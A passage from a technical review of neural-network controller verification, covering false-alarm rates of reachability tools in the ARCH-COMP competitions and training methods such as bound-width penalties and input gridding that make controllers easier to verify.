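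The 2026 tables also leave out some failures. JuliaReach's table has no entry for the navigation benchmark's standard controller, which CORA and CROWN-Reach verified but JuliaReach could not. This would be a third false alarm if JuliaReach's analysis finished. CORA's table marks cart-pole as verified, with an asterisk, but the proof covers only the smaller initial set.

Results from the three tools that analyse sample-and-hold controllers give rough estimates of both rates. The tools produced 38 proofs for full-sized instances and two known false alarms, so $f$ was about 5%, or 7% with the missing navigation result. They also falsified 18 instances, all of which a sound analysis would have flagged. Of the 23 flagged cases in total, at least two and at most five were spurious, so $s$ was between 9% and 22%. Here too, the spurious share is much higher among the alarms that remain after the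 search for violations.

### Verdicts from earlier years

The 2024 and 2025 competitions used the same twelve benchmarks. Results from other tools, or from later years, settle many of their unknown verdicts:

| Competition | Unknown verdicts in the tables | Safe | Real violation | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The one real violation shows that an "unknown" in these tables is not always a false alarm. In 2024, the tool NNV returned "unknown" for the more robust double pendulum controller, while CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations.

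In 2024, CORA returned an unknown verdict for the standard navigation controller after 8.4 seconds, although its simulations found no violation. In 2025 it verified the same instance in 423 seconds by repeatedly splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach had already verified it in 2024, so the false alarm was apparent from that year's tables. In the 2025 report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that this was the only additional instance that any returning tool verified.

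The drop from twelve unknown verdicts to five has little to do with better analysis. Eight of the twelve came from NNV. The 2025 table omits NNV's unknown results, which the text attributes to the method's conservativeness. Including those eight would bring the 2025 total to 13. NNV did not take part in 2026.

A change in JuliaReach's reporting had the opposite effect. In 2024 its table listed the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft as verified, with a note that the initial sets were small. The 2025 table listed both as unknown, although the proofs still covered the same small sets.

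Older results also suggest that many failures to verify were due to the tools. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) report that in 2019 three tools attempted five benchmarks and verified fewer than two each on average. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) compared two years with identical benchmarks and found that two of the three tools verified more instances in 2023 than in 2022. Each newly verified instance had been safe all along, so in 2022 the tool must have raised a false alarm, failed to finish or not attempted the instance.

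### Why no general rate follows

These counts come from very few independent cases. The settled unknown verdicts from all three competitions concern six instances, five of them safe, and the competitions ran the same tools on the same instances year after year. The braking benchmark has 10,000 cells but only one car and one controller, and alarms in neighbouring cells often have the same cause. All 6,536 false alarms in the 1-step analysis came from one method, which rounded the enclosure to whole cells at every step.

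The choice of specification strongly affects $p$. In seven of the twelve competition benchmarks, tools have proved every instance safe for a sample-and-hold controller. Of the seven instances with known violations, five are variants of the VerticalCAS aircraft benchmark with different starting speeds or pilot responses. Without VerticalCAS, the share of settled instances with a violation drops from 33% to 15%. Controllers that engineers have tested thoroughly may have far fewer violations, which would raise the share of flagged regions that are spurious even if the tools stayed the same.

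Researchers also tend to choose examples that show what a new method can do. Cai and colleagues presented their modified taxiing examples to demonstrate the value of greater precision. All three alarms in those examples were false, but that result is not an estimate of how often such alarms are false in practice.

Tuning lowers the number of alarms. The CORA team adjusted the tool's parameters for every benchmark, and JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach used different settings or ways of splitting the initial set for different problems. Without splitting, JuliaReach was too imprecise to verify the Tora benchmark's ReLU controller. An engineer who runs a tool with default settings on a new system should expect a higher false positive rate than the 5% to 7% in the competition.

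Some unknown verdicts may not be alarms. The 2024 table gives a running time of 0.000 seconds for all eight of NNV's unknown results. The report plots an NNV analysis for one of them, so the zeros are probably placeholders, and it is unclear whether the other seven runs produced an enclosure, ran out of time or crashed. JuliaReach's unknown verdict for the quadrotor has a time of 9.5 seconds, but that matches the time of its successful proof for the smaller initial set. In the colour braking benchmark, symbolic analysis had a time limit of 120 seconds and backward analysis had 300, so the three undecided cells may also be timeouts.

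The systems are also small. The braking and taxiing models have two state variables each, and the largest competition models have twelve, with networks in the competition limited to at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In higher dimensions, enclosures are often looser and splitting takes more computation, which tends to raise $f$. Random searches also miss more violations in higher dimensions, so a larger share of the alarms left after a search finds no violation could be real.

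For the braking benchmark, all the counts also depend on the learned image generator. A wider range for its four image numbers would permit more trajectories, so violations could appear in cells that are now safe, and looser bounds on the images could cause more false alarms. Akinwande and colleagues could not count alarms with the colour generator that Cai and colleagues released because the verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 GPU, so they used a smaller generator of their own.

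A better estimate of $f$ would need systems that the tools' developers had not seen. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed such a comparison in their 2024 report, with unfamiliar benchmarks and no parameter tuning. But the 2026 competition used the same twelve benchmarks, and teams still tuned their settings.

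## Controllers and control periods that cause fewer false alarms

The number of false alarms depends on the system as well as on the tool. An engineer who can still change the controller, or how often it acts, can prevent some alarms instead of investigating them afterwards.

### Acting less often

Cai and colleagues slowed the controller in the braking benchmark from 20 decisions a second (20 Hz) to 10 and then to 5. Under their 3-step analysis, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4% and then to 3.5%. As expected, the car also crashed from more starting states when it reacted less often. Simulations found violations in 1.7% more cells at 10 Hz than at 20 Hz, and in 4.4% more at 5 Hz.

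The analysis improved because it rounded its sets to whole cells less often. At 20 Hz, rounding after every control period can restore all the speed a car has lost. At 5 Hz, a car loses 0.506 m/s per period even with its brakes off, more than the 0.3 m/s height of a grid row. Even the fastest car in a row therefore drops to a lower row before the next rounding, whatever the network commands.

Multiplying the control period by the number of steps combined gives the time between roundings, which explains nearly all the differences in their results:

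| Time between roundings | Analysis | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, 1 step | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz, 2 steps | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz, 1 step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, 3 steps | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz, 2 steps | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz, 1 step | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz, 3 steps | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz, 2 steps | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz, 3 steps | 6,035 |

Slowing the controller lengthens the time that each copy of the image generator and controller covers, which takes less computation than adding copies. At 5 Hz, one copy covers 0.2 seconds. At 20 Hz, covering the same time takes four copies, and Cai and colleagues could not go beyond three in practice.

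Slowing the controller from 20 Hz to 5 Hz reduced false alarms but made some cells unsafe. At 20 Hz, the 3-step analysis proved safety for only 2,669 of the 6,536 safe cells. At 5 Hz, simulation found enough violations that at most 6,383 cells can be safe, and the same analysis proved safety for 6,035. The false positive rate therefore fell from 59% to at most 5.5%, but there were at least 153 fewer safe cells. An engineer could instead have kept the faster controller and used tighter methods, since later proofs settled every cell at 20 Hz.

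Tools that do not round to a grid will probably gain less from a longer control period, although every control step still adds some error. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail on the cart-pole benchmark partly because of its high control frequency, 50 decisions a second. But slowing that controller would be risky, because the true reachable set would grow too. With the benchmark's constants, an uncorrected tilt of the pole can grow by about 11% in 0.02 seconds and almost triple in 0.2 seconds.

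### Two networks for the same robot

The navigation benchmark in ARCH-COMP compares two ways of training a controller. Either of two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, can steer the robot past the box to its goal. One learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. The other learned from sets of states, and each adjustment took the whole set into account. Sasaki and colleagues report these results for 2026:

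| Tool | Trained on points | Trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous control) | no result listed | 33 s, 225 pieces |

These tools use different set shapes and bound the network in different ways, so the set-trained network's advantage does not depend on one verifier. In the discrete-time version that Akinwande and colleagues analysed, CLIPPER was about 8 times as fast on the set-trained network as on the other, and CORA was about 36 times as fast. But CROWN-Reach and immrax proved neither network safe in that version.

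This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and tighter bounds may not fully explain the result. Sasaki and colleagues do not report each robot's minimum distance from the box. If the robot with the set-trained controller stays further away, its enclosure can be looser without touching the box.

### Training for tighter enclosures

Ordinary training judges a network by its commands and ignores how hard they are to bound. Suppose the right command is 0.2 for every $x$ between −1 and 1, and a network computes it as

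$$0.2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x).$$

The two ReLU terms cancel for every $x$. But both neurons are unstable, so an analyser that relaxes them separately can at best bound their difference between −1 and 1, and must allow for commands from −0.8 to 1.2. Deleting both neurons would remove all of this overestimation without changing the robot's behaviour, but ordinary training does not reward deleting them.

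A penalty on the width of the computed bounds supplies that reason. It can also push the inputs of neurons away from zero, so that fewer neurons are unstable, and shrink the weights that magnify the remaining gaps. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train a controller this way by repeating three steps:

1. They use CROWN to compute a box around the reachable states at every time step, starting from the whole initial set.
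2. They compute a loss from these boxes. It rises if the boxes are far from the goal or overlap an obstacle, and it includes their total volume, $\sum_t \prod_i (\overline{x}_{t,i} - \underline{x}_{t,i})$, where $\overline{x}_{t,i}$ and $\underline{x}_{t,i}$ are the upper and lower bounds on variable $i$ at step $t$.
3. They calculate how the loss changes with each weight in the network and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it.

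Chaudhury and colleagues tested the volume term by training two controllers for a unicycle model, one with a weight of 4 on the term and the other with a weight of 0.05. Sampled trajectories of the two were almost identical, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight. They show this in plots but give no measurements.

The type of controller mattered too. The first controller's commands were a linear function of the state plus a constant. Its sampled trajectories avoided both obstacles, but its boxes hit one of them, which was probably a false alarm. A small neural network trained with the same loss reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes cleared both obstacles. The method also worked for a quadrotor model with six state variables over 20 steps. The penalties only encourage small boxes and safe paths, so the engineer still has to verify the finished controller.

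Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, add a width penalty to an ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{mean}\,\log(1 + V).$$

$V$ is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all steps and variables, the mean is over the training examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm keeps a few enormous enclosures from dominating the training. Shen and Chou also begin with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen the horizon, because long-horizon enclosures can be large enough early in training to make it unstable.

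Shen and Chou tested the method on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, using 1,000 random initial sets. The enclosures became much smaller, with "only slight degradation" in ordinary performance, but they were still loose on long runs. When they made the quadrotor controller's runs five times as long, the median enclosure had almost 19 times the volume of a box around sampled states, not counting the 42% of runs that ended with an infinite enclosure. Splitting each initial set into eight pieces reduced the ratio to about 6 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

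Large networks that turn camera images into robot movements are harder to bound. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) compares the width of the enclosure with the largest change in the robot's action that an attack produced within the same set of inputs. The median ratio was about 16 after set-based training and more than 500 for three other training methods. The attack may have missed larger changes, so the true ratios could be smaller. But an enclosure 16 times too wide could still cause many false alarms.

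### Giving the network a coarser view

Tian and colleagues avoid relaxing the network. They divide the state space into a grid and add a layer in front of the network. This layer replaces each state variable with the two ends of its grid interval. If the intervals are 0.1 wide, for example, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes 0.3 and 0.4 for the first variable and 0.2 and 0.3 for the second. Every state in a grid cell therefore gets the same command.

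At each step, BBReach, the tool by Tian and colleagues, cuts the current enclosure along the grid lines and runs the network once for each piece, since all inputs in a piece are rounded to the same value. It then encloses the plant's motion under that one command and merges neighbouring results to keep their number down. The plant's equations and the merging still add excess, but the network adds none. Bak and Tran similarly rounded the inputs of the ACAS Xu network, whereas Tian and colleagues add the rounding before training so that the network can learn to work with it.

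Four kinds of network were trained for each of seven tasks, and BBReach verified all 28 systems. Polar verified 24 systems and Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 it supports, but these used conventionally trained networks for the same tasks, so the comparison tests the controllers and the tools together. BBReach's running time hardly depended on network size. On a single processor core, it took about 15 seconds for both the small and the large tanh network in a cruise control task, while Polar took 84 seconds for the small one and 677 for the large one.

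The number of grid cells limits the method. An enclosure that spans ten intervals in each variable overlaps 100 cells with two variables and a million with six. A finer grid lets the controller react more precisely but slows the analysis, and Tian and colleagues found that very fine grids raised the running time sharply.

### The cost of an easier controller

All these methods change the controller to make it easier to verify, which could make it perform worse. However, a smoother controller may also be more robust, because a small sensor error then causes only a small change in the command.

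This is only partly true. Suppose a system follows $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$, where the controller commands $u = -kx$ and the disturbance $w$ is at most 0.01 in size. Lowering $k$ from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the controller smoother, so if an analyser loses the link between state and command, its interval grows by at least 10% per step instead of at least 50%. But the weaker controller corrects disturbances more slowly, so in the long run they can push the state as far as $0.01/k$ from zero, which is 0.1 instead of 0.02.

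A penalty on the enclosure's width discourages commands that are hard to bound. It also discourages controllers that let disturbances build up, because the enclosure has to contain the true reachable set. Cai and colleagues point out that a controller that converges quickly shrinks the reachable set, which can offset some of the analysis's overestimate. Their less thoroughly trained taxiing controller converged more slowly and caused a false alarm in the baseline analysis.

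The reported performance figures mostly support the reply, but they are limited. Tian and colleagues trained each network five times with and without the extra layer and found comparable rewards. The layer added less than eight seconds to training. Shen and Chou found that controllers and models trained for small enclosures did about as well as ordinary ones under small disturbances. Under large disturbances, planning with ordinary models became much less successful, especially for the quadrotor. The best results came from combining the specially trained models with a planner that also computed reachable sets, so training explains only part of the improvement. Sasaki and colleagues report no performance comparison for the navigation robot.

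A controller's name is no substitute for such figures. Of the two double pendulum controllers, only the one labelled "more robust" violates its specification, although its specification is also stricter.

Retraining cannot settle alarms about a controller already in service, because the retrained network is a different controller and a proof about it does not apply to the old one. Sometimes a simple fact about the rest of the system can help instead. In the braking benchmark, the last layer limits every command to between 0 and 1, so the network can never make the car accelerate. Akinwande and colleagues use this to prove cells safe without analysing the network. They assume the car never brakes and check whether it would still stop before the obstacle.

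With the benchmark's constants, a car that never brakes stops from speed $v$ within about $v^2/5.06$ metres. By this rule, about 3,800 of the 10,000 cells are safe whatever the network commands, compared with the 2,669 that the 3-step analysis verified at 20 Hz. The rule covers this many cells only because the modelled car slows by 2.53 m/s every second with its brakes off. If it slowed half as quickly, the rule would cover about 2,700 cells.
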